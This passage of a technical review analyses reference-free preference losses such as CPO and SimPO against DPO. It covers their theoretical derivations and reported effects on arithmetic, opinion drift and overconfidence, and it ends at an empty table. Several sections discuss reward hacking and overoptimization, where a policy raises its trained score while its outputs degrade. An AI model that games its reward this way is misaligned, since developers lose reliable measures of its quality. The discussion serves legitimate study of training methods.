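*Contrastive Preference Optimization* defends the uniform reference with a theorem. Let π_w be an ideal policy that exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses, and let L(π_θ; π_ref) be the DPO loss with a given reference. Theorem 1 states that

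L(π_θ; π_w) + C ≤ L(π_θ; U),

where C doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The reference on the left is therefore the policy that training is meant to reach, whereas DPO normally uses the SFT model that training starts from. Nobody has the ideal policy, but the loss on the right doesn't need it.

The proof is short. For a single pair, write a = π_θ(y_w|x)^β, b = π_θ(y_l|x)^β and c = π_w(y_l|x)^β.

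1. Assume that π_w(y_w|x) = 1 and that π_w(y_l|x) lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The reference term for y_w is then log 1 = 0, and the expression inside DPO's sigmoid is log a − log b + log c.
2. The sigmoid of this expression equals ac/(ac + b), so the loss is −log a − log c + log(ac + b).
3. The term log c is fixed during training. Adding C = log c to the loss removes it and leaves −log a + log(ac + b).
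4. Since c is at most 1, ac + b is at most a + b. The quantity in step 3 is therefore at most −log a + log(a + b).
5. This last expression equals −log σ(log a − log b), which is CPO's preference term. Averaging over all pairs gives the theorem.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption in step 1 makes the DPO loss on the left infinite for every policy. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so if y_w has probability 1, y_l must have probability 0, and log c is minus infinity. DPO's derivation excludes such a reference because it requires every response to have a nonzero probability.

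A weaker assumption, which the paper doesn't make, repairs the proof. It is that the ideal policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the other. If c is defined as [π_w(y_l|x)/π_w(y_w|x)]^β, then c is at most 1 and every step still works. The assumption is reasonable for an ideal policy, but it often fails for an ordinary SFT model. In the example pair, the reference log-probabilities are −26 for the preferred response and −11 for the other, so log c is 1.5. DPO's loss plus this constant is 0.644 + 1.5 = 2.144, which is above CPO's 1.620, so the inequality is reversed.

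Even the repaired theorem gives only a weak guarantee, that the DPO loss against the ideal policy is at most CPO's preference term plus −log c. Suppose the ideal policy gives the preferred response a log-probability 15 higher than the rejected one. With β = 0.1, −log c is 1.5, so the bound allows a DPO loss of up to 1.5 even when the CPO preference loss is zero. A policy identical to its reference has a DPO loss of only 0.693. The guarantee weakens as the ideal policy separates the two responses more clearly. An upper bound also doesn't imply that the same policy minimizes both losses.

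The two losses push the policy in the same direction, but DPO with the ideal reference would keep pushing for longer. For a pair that the policy already ranks correctly with a CPO margin of 2, CPO multiplies the gradient by 0.12, while DPO with this reference would multiply it by 0.38, because the reference would act like a target margin of 1.5. The argument therefore supports including a margin, as SimPO does with γ, more than it supports leaving it out, as CPO does.

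The paper also calls the preference term a successful approximation of the DPO loss, because CPO matched or beat a version of DPO with an added SFT term. Those results support CPO as a training method but provide little evidence about the theorem, since the DPO runs used an ordinary reference model.

CPO's SFT term is better justified. The KL divergence from the ideal policy to the trained one, KL(π_w ‖ π_θ), equals a constant minus the average of log π_θ(y|x) over responses drawn from π_w. If the preferred responses in the dataset are drawn from π_w, SFT on them minimizes this divergence, and we don't have to assume that one response has a probability of 1.

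### From a uniform reference to an entropy bonus

The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)], measures how widely it spreads its probability. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and largest for one that chooses uniformly. If there are N possible responses, each has a probability of 1/N under the uniform reference, and

KL(π ‖ U) = E[log π(y|x)] − log(1/N) = log N − H(π).

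Putting this into the RLHF objective gives

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ U) = E[r(x,y)] + β H(π) − β log N.

The last term is constant, so the objective is to maximize reward plus an entropy bonus. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the maximum-entropy objective and often use it to encourage exploration. In preference training, it replaces the penalty for diverging from the SFT model with a bonus for variety of any kind.

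Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the reference-free preference loss from this objective two months after SimPO appeared. Çağatan and Akgün later built on their result to give SimPO a theoretical basis. The steps follow those for DPO. With α as the weight of the entropy bonus, the optimal policy is

π_r(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) exp(r(x,y)/α), with Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x,y)/α).

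This is DPO's formula without the factor π_ref(y|x). Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = α log π_r(y|x) + α log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, which removes α log Z(x), and the probability that a judge prefers y_w is

σ( α log π_r(y_w|x) − α log π_r(y_l|x) ).

Replacing π_r with the policy π_θ and taking the negative logarithm gives CPO's preference term, with α in place of β. Both papers also prove that α log π(y|x) can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO's implicit reward has the same property, so dropping the reference doesn't limit which preferences the loss can express.

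Replacing the reference with a uniform prior changes which policy is optimal. Suppose a prompt has two fluent answers, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 under the SFT model and rewards of 1 and 0, and a million gibberish strings, each with a reward of 0 and almost no probability under the SFT model. With β = 1, DPO's optimum gives the fluent answers probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46. The maximum-entropy optimum gives them a combined probability of about 4 in a million, because each gibberish string gets the same probability as the second answer. For the fluent answers to keep half the probability, every gibberish string would need a reward of about −12.5.

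Under a uniform prior, the reward has to contain everything that distinguishes language from gibberish. Preference data can't provide this information, because the pairs almost never compare an answer with gibberish.

Models trained without a reference don't normally write gibberish, though, because training starts from a fluent model and stops long before it could reach the theoretical optimum. Like DPO's KL penalty, the entropy bonus describes only that optimum, and the preference loss never computes an entropy. The derivation describes what the loss would favour with unlimited data and training, and is a poor guide to what one epoch on 60,000 pairs will produce.

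### Uniform over responses or uniform over tokens?

A uniform distribution over responses can exist only if the number of responses is finite, which requires a maximum length. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, so each additional token of length multiplies the number of possible responses by 32,000. Nearly all possible responses therefore have the maximum length, and a random draw would almost always be a string of random tokens of that length.

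Another candidate for the uniform prior gives every token a probability of 1/32,000 at each step. One of these tokens ends the response, so responses need no maximum length, though they would average 32,000 tokens. Each token has a log-probability of −10.37, so a response of |y| tokens has a total log-probability of −10.37|y|. When two responses differ in length, their totals differ, so the reference no longer cancels from the DPO loss.

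*Contrastive Preference Optimization* doesn't state which distribution it means, but its cancellation works only for the first. A calculation on the example pair, which goes beyond the paper, shows how much the choice matters. With β = 0.1, DPO would give these results:

| Reference | Log-probability of preferred response | Log-probability of dispreferred response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
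| SFT model | −26 | −11 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| Uniform over responses (CPO) | Same for both | Same for both | −1.4 | 1.620 |
| Uniform over tokens | −207.5 | −103.7 | 9.0 | 0.0001 |

If the reference is uniform over responses, the loss treats the pair as badly misranked, but if it is uniform over tokens, the loss treats the pair as so clearly correct that training would practically ignore it. The policy and the responses are the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the preferred response being 10 tokens longer.

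The two uniform references have opposite length biases. When the reference is uniform over responses, each token lowers the implicit reward, so short responses tend to score higher. When it is uniform over tokens, any token with a probability above 1 in 32,000 raises the implicit reward, so long responses nearly always score higher. The SFT model falls in between. With it as the reference, DPO subtracts an average of −1.3 per token from the preferred response's log-probability and −1.1 from the other's, close to the policy's own averages of −1.2 and −1.0. DPO's partial correction for length depends on these realistic per-token log-probabilities.

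The two references also imply different objectives. For the token-level reference, the KL divergence is 10.37 times the average response length, minus the policy's entropy. The policy would then maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, minus a penalty of about 1.04 units of reward per token at β = 0.1. The objective is just reward plus an entropy bonus only when the reference is uniform over responses.

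### Length normalization and the target margin

SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length, and this changes which uniform distribution cancels. Under the token-level one, every response averages −10.37 per token, whatever its length. With β = 2, length-normalized DPO gives the example pair a margin of

2 × [(−1.2 + 10.37) − (−1.0 + 10.37)] = −0.4,

which is exactly SimPO's reward difference. SimPO with γ = 0 is therefore length-normalized DPO with a token-level uniform reference. The distribution behind CPO doesn't cancel here, because dividing the same log U by 20 and by 10 gives two different numbers. The two methods both drop the reference model, but the uniform references they imply are not the same.

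*AlphaDPO* (2024), which proposes a reward margin that adapts to each pair, contains a theorem close to this one. It presents SimPO as DPO with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and it also tries to account for the target margin, by setting

γ = β [log U(y_w|x) − log U(y_l|x)].

If U were the same uniform distribution for both responses, length normalization would make this difference zero. To get a nonzero difference, the proof makes U uniform over a different subset of the vocabulary for each response. For γ/β to equal 0.8, the value in SimPO's Mistral-Base setup, the dispreferred response's subset would have to be 2.2 times as large as the preferred response's.

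DPO's reference model assigns a probability to a response given the prompt, and that probability can't depend on which response a judge later preferred. AlphaDPO's reference would have to give the same response two different probabilities if it won one comparison and lost another, so it isn't a reference model in DPO's sense. The construction restates the margin in DPO's terms without explaining where the margin comes from.

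Çağatan and Akgün write that length normalization and the target margin do not follow from the maximum-entropy derivation, and present both as practical additions. The derivation accounts for scoring responses by the policy's own log-probabilities, but not for these two features, which distinguish SimPO from CPO's preference term.

Length normalization can in fact be derived almost exactly, from a different starting point. Çağatan and Akgün describe the normalization as scaling α with the length of the response. If the entropy bonus itself is divided by length, the policy maximizes the average of r(x,y) − (α/|y|) log π(y|x). Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

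r(x,y) = (α/|y|) [log π(y|x) + 1] + μ(x),

where μ(x) depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the rewards of two responses removes μ(x) and leaves SimPO's reward difference plus a small extra term, α/|y_w| − α/|y_l|. For the example pair with α = 2, the extra term is −0.1. For responses of 200 and 400 tokens, it is only 0.005. Çağatan and Akgün use this kind of bonus in their online experiments, though their derivation of SimPO doesn't start from it. The price is an objective that gives more weight to variety among short responses than among long ones, which is hard to justify except by its results. No similar change produces γ.

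### Testing the loss without its additions

CPO, ORPO and SimPO all add something to the bare comparison of log-probabilities, so their results can't isolate the effect of a uniform prior. Liu and colleagues tested the bare loss, with no SFT term, length normalization or margin. They started from a Mistral 7B model that Zephyr's developers had fine-tuned on UltraChat, and trained it on UltraFeedback for three epochs. For each objective, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and reported the best value of β.

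They also tried using the SFT model's probability for the response without the prompt, p(y), as the reference. This falls between the uniform reference and DPO's because it contains information about fluent text but none about the question. It follows from basing the reward on p(x|y), the probability of the prompt given the response. By Bayes' theorem, p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x)/p(y), and p(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. In the table, ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the preferred response the higher probability.

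| Reference | Best β | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Ranking accuracy | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 7.57% | 43.5% | 205 |
| None | 100 | 12.84% | 69.7% | 745 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63% | 60.2% | 389 |
| SFT model with the prompt (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 359 |

The bare loss improved the model, but its win rate was 3.41 points below DPO's and its answers were more than twice as long. A reference that only reflects general fluency brought the length most of the way back to DPO's. This fits the calculation above, in which the reference corrects for length by estimating how much ordinary tokens lower the log-probability. The same reference raised the win rate by only 0.79 points over the bare loss, which could be noise. DPO's remaining lead suggests that the reference's information about the prompt is also useful,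 although one model with one score per setting is weak evidence.

The best β for the bare loss was 10,000 times DPO's. Liu and colleagues suggest that higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. The loss gives a more concrete explanation. If judges prefer a response 95% of the time, its reward should be about 3 higher than its rival's. Without a reference, that means a log-probability gap of 300 at β = 0.01, but only 0.03 at β = 100. A large β therefore lets training stop once the preferred response is only slightly more likely than its rival.

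It also concentrates training on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, and in most of these the preferred response is the longer one. That would explain the long answers, as it does for SimPO without length normalization.

Liu and colleagues also examined the end-of-sequence token, which a model writes to finish its answer. Averaged over several values of β, the bare loss pushed this token's probability to greater extremes than DPO did, but separated preferred from dispreferred responses less. They conclude that the reference helps stabilize the model's behaviour. Its protection is limited, though, since DPO still reduced the end-of-sequence token's probability more than that of any other common token, and the reduction grew as β fell.

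The ranking accuracies suggest that forcing total log-probabilities into the right order may damage a model with or without a reference. The bare loss ordered more pairs correctly than DPO at its best β, yet the resulting model wrote worse answers. When Liu and colleagues lowered DPO's β to 0.005, its ranking accuracy rose to 70.4% and its win rate fell to 12.36%, both close to the figures for the bare loss.

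DPO's advantage also depended on tuning β. At the common setting of β = 0.1, DPO scored 14.03%, below ORPO's 14.7% in a comparable setup, and it pulled ahead only at lower values. With a second model, Tülu 2 7B, DPO degenerated at β = 0.005, so having a fluent reference in the loss doesn't guarantee fluent output if β is too small.

### Where fluency comes from without a reference

The policy gets most of its fluency from the SFT model it starts from. That model already gives gibberish a very low probability, and nothing in the preference loss directly raises that probability or keeps it low. Çağatan and Akgün note that a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from its reference and pulls it back, while an entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy toward the reference.

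For training on a fixed dataset, this contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because DPO's loss doesn't change when both log-probabilities fall equally. Çağatan and Akgün go further and suggest that, with fixed data, the reference mainly supplies a bounded margin. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, the reference model's log-probability differences stayed within a fairly narrow range. However, they plotted batch averages, which vary much less than individual pairs do, so the plot can't show whether one fixed margin would suit most pairs.

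A low learning rate is another safeguard. Çağatan and Akgün trained the same Pythia model with SimPO on a Reddit summarization dataset. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, every SimPO run overoptimized: the model kept improving by the measure it was trained on while its summaries got worse. The log-probabilities of responses fell sharply, and larger margins made the overoptimization worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO performed much better. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the learning rate can act as an anchor. It is less selective than a reference model, because it slows useful changes as much as harmful ones. The experiment used a small model and a single run per setting, so it doesn't show which learning rates are safe for larger models.

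Meng and colleagues, who also used low learning rates, report that SimPO's KL divergence from the SFT model stayed "reasonably small" even though nothing in the loss limits it. They measured it on preferred responses from a held-out set, whereas RLHF averages the KL divergence over responses that the policy generates. A policy could stay close to the SFT model on good answers while its own output got worse, so the measurement is better evidence about text like the training data than about other text.

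The dataset also provides some protection, because both responses in a pair are normally fluent. The policy learns from comparisons between real answers, and training never rewards it for strange text of its own. This protection disappears when the policy generates its own training responses and a reward model scores them.

An SFT term is the most direct substitute for the information about language that the reference provides, because it raises the probability of fluent text at every step. In the X-ALMA experiments, adding an SFT term prevented SimPO from collapsing. As in CPO, however, the term keeps the model close only to the preferred responses.

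## Capability loss and drift in models trained with SimPO

A model can stay fluent after preference training but lose skills it had before. After Meng and colleagues released SimPO versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, many users reported lower scores on tests of specific abilities, including GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects). The researchers traced much of the loss to the learning rate. It is less clear whether a reference model would have prevented it, because models trained with DPO, which uses a reference model, also lost arithmetic ability.

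### The released Llama 3 checkpoint

Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates. They tested the models on GSM8K and MMLU zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt. The highest rate produced the released model.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
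| SimPO, 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Meng and colleagues describe a trade-off between chat benchmarks and other abilities, but the losses were not proportional to the chat gains. Raising the learning rate from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ added 5.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered GSM8K by 0.9 points. Doubling it to 10⁻⁶ added another 9.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered GSM8K by 19.6 points and MMLU by 7.4. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so each score on it has a standard error of about 1 point. The small losses at the lower rates could therefore be noise, but the 19.6-point loss is too large to be.

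The middle run kept two-thirds of the chat improvement with almost no measured damage. But the damaged model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, so a developer who tuned only for that benchmark would have chosen it.

In five-shot tests, where the prompt begins with five solved examples, the same checkpoint's MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points, from 67.06% to 66.51%, compared with 6.8 points zero-shot. The model therefore still had most of the knowledge that MMLU measures. The examples may have helped by showing the answer format, which the model no longer produced reliably without them. Meng and colleagues also mention mismatched chat templates as a possible cause of low scores. But format can't explain all of the losses, because the five-shot GSM8K score fell from 68.69% to 55.65%.

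The 13-point fall on GSM8K is hidden in the model's mean score across six benchmarks, which rose from 66.89% to 67.73%. The model gained 12.2 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model endorses common misconceptions, and 5.6 on ARC, a set of school science questions. These gains more than offset the fall.

### Why did Gemma 2 lose so little?

Meng and colleagues also tried three learning rates for SimPO on Gemma-2-9B-it. The tests of mathematics and knowledge were again zero-shot.

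| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1% | 87.4% | 72.7% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| SimPO, 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7% | 88.3% | 72.2% |
| SimPO, 8 × 10⁻⁷ (released) | 72.4% | 88.0% | 72.2% |
| SimPO, 10⁻⁶ | 71.0% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

The released model gained 21.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost half a point on MMLU. Training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which damaged Llama, left the GSM8K score unchanged. Both models were trained on their own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by the reward model ArmoRM. So neither the learning rate nor this way of building the data is enough by itself to cause the damage. Meng and colleagues suggest that the two starting checkpoints differ in some underlying property, which they leave for others to identify.

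Gemma may not have changed as much. Its gain on AlpacaEval 2 falls between those of the two stronger Llama runs, 18.6 and 27.7 points, and the run that gained 18.6 did little harm. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, but the same step can change one model's output much more than another's. When the learning rate reached 10⁻⁶, Gemma's chat score had also stopped rising and its MMLU score had started to slip, although both changes are small enough to be noise. Runs at higher rates would show whether Gemma has a breaking point too.

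Gemma's skills may also have been more robust before SimPO training. If a model gives the correct number a high probability at each step of a calculation, its probabilities can shift somewhat without changing the answer. Measuring how much training changed each model's output could help separate these explanations.

### Does a reference model protect arithmetic?

If the missing reference model caused the loss, DPO should have avoided it. Meng and colleagues' five-shot GSM8K scores, in percent, show that it didn't:

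| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct, PairRM labels | Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.13 | 40.49 | 46.32 | 68.69 | 68.69 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 40.33 | 38.67 | 49.81 | 54.51 |
| SimPO | 22.21 | 35.25 | 31.54 | 50.72 | 55.65 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 38.74 | 46.93 | 67.40 | 67.78 |
| ORPO | 42.15 | 36.85 | 50.04 | 64.59 | 66.72 |

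On Llama-3-Instruct, DPO lost slightly more than SimPO with both sets of labels. But on Llama-3-Base and Mistral-Instruct, SimPO scored 7.1 and 5.1 points below DPO. DPO's reference model may therefore have limited the loss in those two setups, but it didn't do so consistently.

An SFT term, which CPO and ORPO both have, is a better predictor of retained capability than a reference model. Meng and colleagues also tested RRHF and SLiC-HF, two older ranking losses that have an SFT term and no reference model. With PairRM labels on Llama-3-Instruct, all four methods with an SFT term scored between 64.59% and 67.40%. The four methods with a reference model and no SFT term (DPO, IPO, KTO and R-DPO) scored between 43.90% and 58.23%.

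The pattern has exceptions. On Mistral-Base, RRHF fell to 4.78% despite its SFT term, while KTO rose to 38.51% without one. ORPO lost about 4 points on each Instruct model. Its large gains on the Base models may reflect new learning, since UltraFeedback's preferred answers came from other models, some of them much stronger.

CPO and ORPO may have preserved arithmetic partly because they barely changed the model. With PairRM labels, they raised Llama-3-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score by less than 3 points, compared with 14.3 for DPO and 18.7 for SimPO. But with ArmoRM labels, ORPO gained 12.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost only 2.0 on GSM8K, whereas DPO with PairRM labels gained a similar amount and lost 18.9 on GSM8K. This suggests that the SFT term also helps, although the two runs used different preference data.

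Arithmetic is probably more fragile than knowledge because a solution depends on many steps. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will solve 82% of such problems. If training lowers per-step accuracy to 94%, it will solve only 54%. The same change would lower accuracy on questions that require a single recalled fact by just 4 points.

Meng and colleagues suggest that preference training could weaken individual steps by widening the gap between two responses without making the preferred one more likely. They cite earlier research that found this especially harmful for mathematics, where changing one token can make a correct answer wrong, such as changing "2 + 2 = 4" to "2 + 2 = 5". This explanation applies to both DPO and SimPO because both reward only the gap.

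### What an SFT term recovers and what it costs

Adding an SFT term to SimPO tests its effect more directly. Meng and colleagues did this with Llama-3-Instruct and the ArmoRM labels:

| | GSM8K, five-shot | MMLU, five-shot | TruthfulQA, zero-shot | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 68.69% | 67.06% | 51.66% | 26.0% |
| SimPO | 55.65% | 66.51% | 63.86% | 53.7% |
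| SimPO with an SFT term | 64.06% | 66.74% | 60.52% | 41.4% |

The term recovered about two-thirds of the lost GSM8K score but removed 44% of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. The raw win rate fell by a similar amount, from 47.5% to 36.5%, so the length adjustment isn't responsible for the drop.

In this setup, the SFT term partly substitutes for a reference model, because the preferred responses were the best of five generated by the starting model. Imitating them pulls the policy back towards a slightly improved version of that model. If the preferred responses came from another source, the same term could pull the policy away from the starting model.

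Lowering the learning rate may work better than adding an SFT term. SimPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷ reached 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the run with the SFT term, and lost 1.5 points on zero-shot GSM8K. The run with the SFT term lost 4.6 points on five-shot GSM8K. Scores from the two tests aren't directly comparable, but the released model lost more on the zero-shot test, so that test is unlikely to understate the low-rate run's loss. A developer could also combine the two methods or reduce the weight of the SFT term.

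### How far the policy moves

The original SimPO experiments gave a reassuring picture of drift, with only a small KL divergence from the starting model on held-out preferred responses. Meng and colleagues offer three reasons:

- The learning rate was low.
- The preference data covered many domains and tasks.
- Large language models can learn from new data without forgetting much of what they know.

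The later checkpoint studies support the first reason for Llama but complicate the other two. Llama and Gemma were trained on answers to prompts from the same varied dataset, but only Llama forgot much. Robustness to new data evidently differs between models, and a varied set of prompts doesn't guarantee it.

The KL measurements also came from Mistral-Base, which Meng and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, less than a third of the rate that damaged Llama. SimPO still lowered the model's five-shot GSM8K score by 5.9 points. A model can therefore show a small KL divergence on chat responses and still do worse on another kind of task.

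Increasing β reduced the divergence for both DPO and SimPO, with a stronger effect for DPO at high values. In SimPO, this is probably because a larger β makes the gradient from each pair fade sooner, leaving the policy closer to its starting point. On Mistral-Base, a smaller β could give a higher AlpacaEval 2 score despite the greater divergence. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak starting model may not be worthwhile. On Llama-3-Instruct, a stronger model, a large β such as 10 sometimes worked better.

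The SimPO paper notes that the method could in principle lead to reward hacking, in which the policy reaches a low loss while its output degenerates. The paper reports no such collapse with proper tuning, and lists adding an SFT term as one way to prevent it.

The closest result to degeneration was the repetitive text from the runs without length normalization. In those runs, Mistral-Base's answers were 26% longer on AlpacaEval 2 and 22% longer on Arena-Hard than with the full SimPO loss. Mistral-Instruct's were 26% longer on Arena-Hard but 6% shorter on AlpacaEval 2, even though its win rate there fell by 13 points. Average length is therefore an unreliable warning sign, and a developer would need to read the answers or check them for repetition.

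Research on unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen material, offers an analogy. One such method, SimNPO, uses this loss on each response to be forgotten:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) log σ( −(β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) − γ )

Apart from the factor 2/β, this is SimPO's loss without the preferred response. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained this way often moved far from the original and became much less useful, even with an added term for text the model should retain, which plays a role similar to an SFT term. *Unlearning That Lasts* attributes this to the lack of any term that controls deviation from the base model. SimPO is less exposed to this problem because its preferred responses give the policy something to move towards. The comparison is most relevant when SimPO widens the gap mainly by lowering the probability of dispreferred responses.

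### Shifts in expressed opinions

Drift can also change the positions a model takes on contested questions. *Value Drifts* measured this with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They compared the average probabilities before and after training.

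The two responses in an ordinary preference pair usually express similar opinions, so the researchers had a Qwen model write, for each of 9,453 prompts, one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They made two versions of the resulting dataset, one with the supporting answers labeled as preferred and the other with the opposing answers labeled as preferred.

The table shows the changes in average stance probability. The results on the built dataset come from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

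| Preference data | Stance measured | Method | Immigration | Abortion | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting answers preferred | Support | DPO | +0.53 | +0.84 | +0.44 |
| Supporting answers preferred | Support | SimPO | +0.15 | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| Opposing answers preferred | Oppose | DPO | +0.46 | +0.90 | +0.57 |
| Opposing answers preferred | Oppose | SimPO | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
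| UltraFeedback | Support | DPO | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| UltraFeedback | Support | SimPO | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.27 |

On the built dataset, SimPO shifted opinions much less than DPO did. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed the same contrast on immigration, where support rose by 0.56 under DPO and 0.07 under SimPO. The researchers attribute SimPO's smaller shifts to its target margin, arguing that a pair's effect on training fades quickly once the policy reaches the margin.

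The learning rate is a more likely cause. DPO ran at 10⁻⁵ and SimPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷, a 20-fold difference, with the same batch size and number of epochs. The margin explanation also fits poorly with the loss, since SimPO still pushes at half its maximum strength when a pair reaches the target margin. If the margin limited the drift, changing γ should have mattered, but the drift stayed much the same across a wide range of values. The experiment shows that SimPO changes opinions slowly at a low learning rate, which doesn't establish that its objective is inherently more conservative than DPO's.

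With UltraFeedback, however, SimPO raised support more than DPO did on all three topics, despite its much lower learning rate. On immigration and climate action, the rise was about as large as when the training data explicitly favoured supporting answers, so a shift of this size doesn't require labels that favour a position.

Some of the shift may come from the model refusing less often. In the WildChat conversations studied, 72.3% of the responses were neutral, and 62% of a sample of those neutral responses were refusals. A model fine-tuned on these conversations learns to avoid taking sides, and chat training may partly undo that habit. The stance scores don't distinguish fewer refusals from a change in stance, because both count as a move from neutral to support. A developer who wants a model to stay neutral on politics would not want the shift, whatever its cause.

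### Confident false answers

SimPO rewards average log-probability, which is also a common measure of a model's confidence in its answer, so training with it may make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate. SimPO raised TruthfulQA scores in all of Meng and colleagues' setups, which is encouraging, but TruthfulQA tests whether a model recognizes misconceptions rather than whether it recalls obscure facts.

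Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested recall with 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, they trained one model with DPO and one with SimPO, each for one epoch on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The share in the third column follows from their counts:

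| | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of errors that are confident | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 47.8% | 1,615 | 13.9% | 3.61 |
| DPO | 47.1% | 1,641 | 13.9% | 3.92 |
| SimPO | 45.4% | 1,687 | 13.9% | 3.80 |

In Huang and colleagues' results, SimPO lost 2.4 points of accuracy and DPO lost 0.7, a difference that is unlikely to be noise with this many questions. SimPO's confident errors rose only in proportion to its errors as a whole, so a wrong answer from the SimPO model was no more likely to be confident than one from the original model. Huang and colleagues conclude that SimPO caused the most severe overconfidence and that the reference model has a stabilizing role, but their results are much weaker evidence of growing overconfidence than of lost factual recall.

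Their proposed mechanism doesn't explain why SimPO did worse either. They argue that preference losses keep pushing apart the scores of competing answers, even when the model has no knowledge to justify a choice. The last column of the table shows this as the gap between the two highest token scores at the start of an answer. DPO widened that gap more than SimPO did, yet lost less accuracy. They also find the same weakness in both objectives mathematically, so their analysis gives no reason to expect more harm from SimPO.

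The comparison may also have put SimPO at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues trained models with SimPO and DPO under identical conditions, but earlier experiments showed that SimPO can need a lower learning rate. With one run at a single margin setting, we can't tell how much of the result is due to the missing reference model and how much to an unsuitable learning rate.

Prolonged training can make a model less accurate and more confident when wrong even if the loss includes a reference model. In a longer experiment, Huang and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with DPO for ten epochs. Between the first epoch and the eighth, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%, and confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409. This time the share of errors that were confident also grew, from 14% to 19%.

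## Replacing the KL penalty with entropy in online training

CPO, ORPO and SimPO all learn from a fixed set of responses. If SimPO amounts to maximum-entropy learning on such data, an entropy bonus might also replace the KL penalty when a model trains on responses it has just written. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on a summarization task, and it mostly failed. The models' reward scores rose while their summaries got worse. But several teams have dropped the KL penalty when training models on mathematics problems, with good results. Whether online training needs a KL penalty seems to depend on what scores the responses.

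### Training on fresh samples

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes DPO as entirely offline because its preference pairs come from a static dataset. In online training, the policy generates new responses at every step, a reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can produce better responses than any in a dataset, but it can also produce responses that the reward model overrates. Training then makes those responses more common, which can lead to overoptimization.

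Çağatan and Akgün used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. If four summaries have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first is 1.33 above the average of the other three, so the update raises its probability. The last is 1.33 below the average of the other three, so the update lowers its probability. Unlike PPO, RLOO doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward.

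The two types of run added different terms to the reward model's score r_φ:

- KL penalty: r_φ(x,y) − β [log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]
- Entropy bonus: r_φ(x,y) − (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

The second formula gives extra reward to responses with a low average log-probability. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this extra reward is an entropy bonus divided by length, as in the maximum-entropy interpretation of SimPO.

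Çağatan and Akgün trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of research models released in 2023. The models trained for about one epoch on summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset in at most 53 tokens. The KL runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and usually a β of 0.05. For the entropy bonus, Çağatan and Akgün tried six values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, mostly at lower learning rates. They measured quality by having GPT-4o-mini compare each model's summaries with the dataset's reference summaries.

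### Results by model size

| Model | Added term | Learning rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
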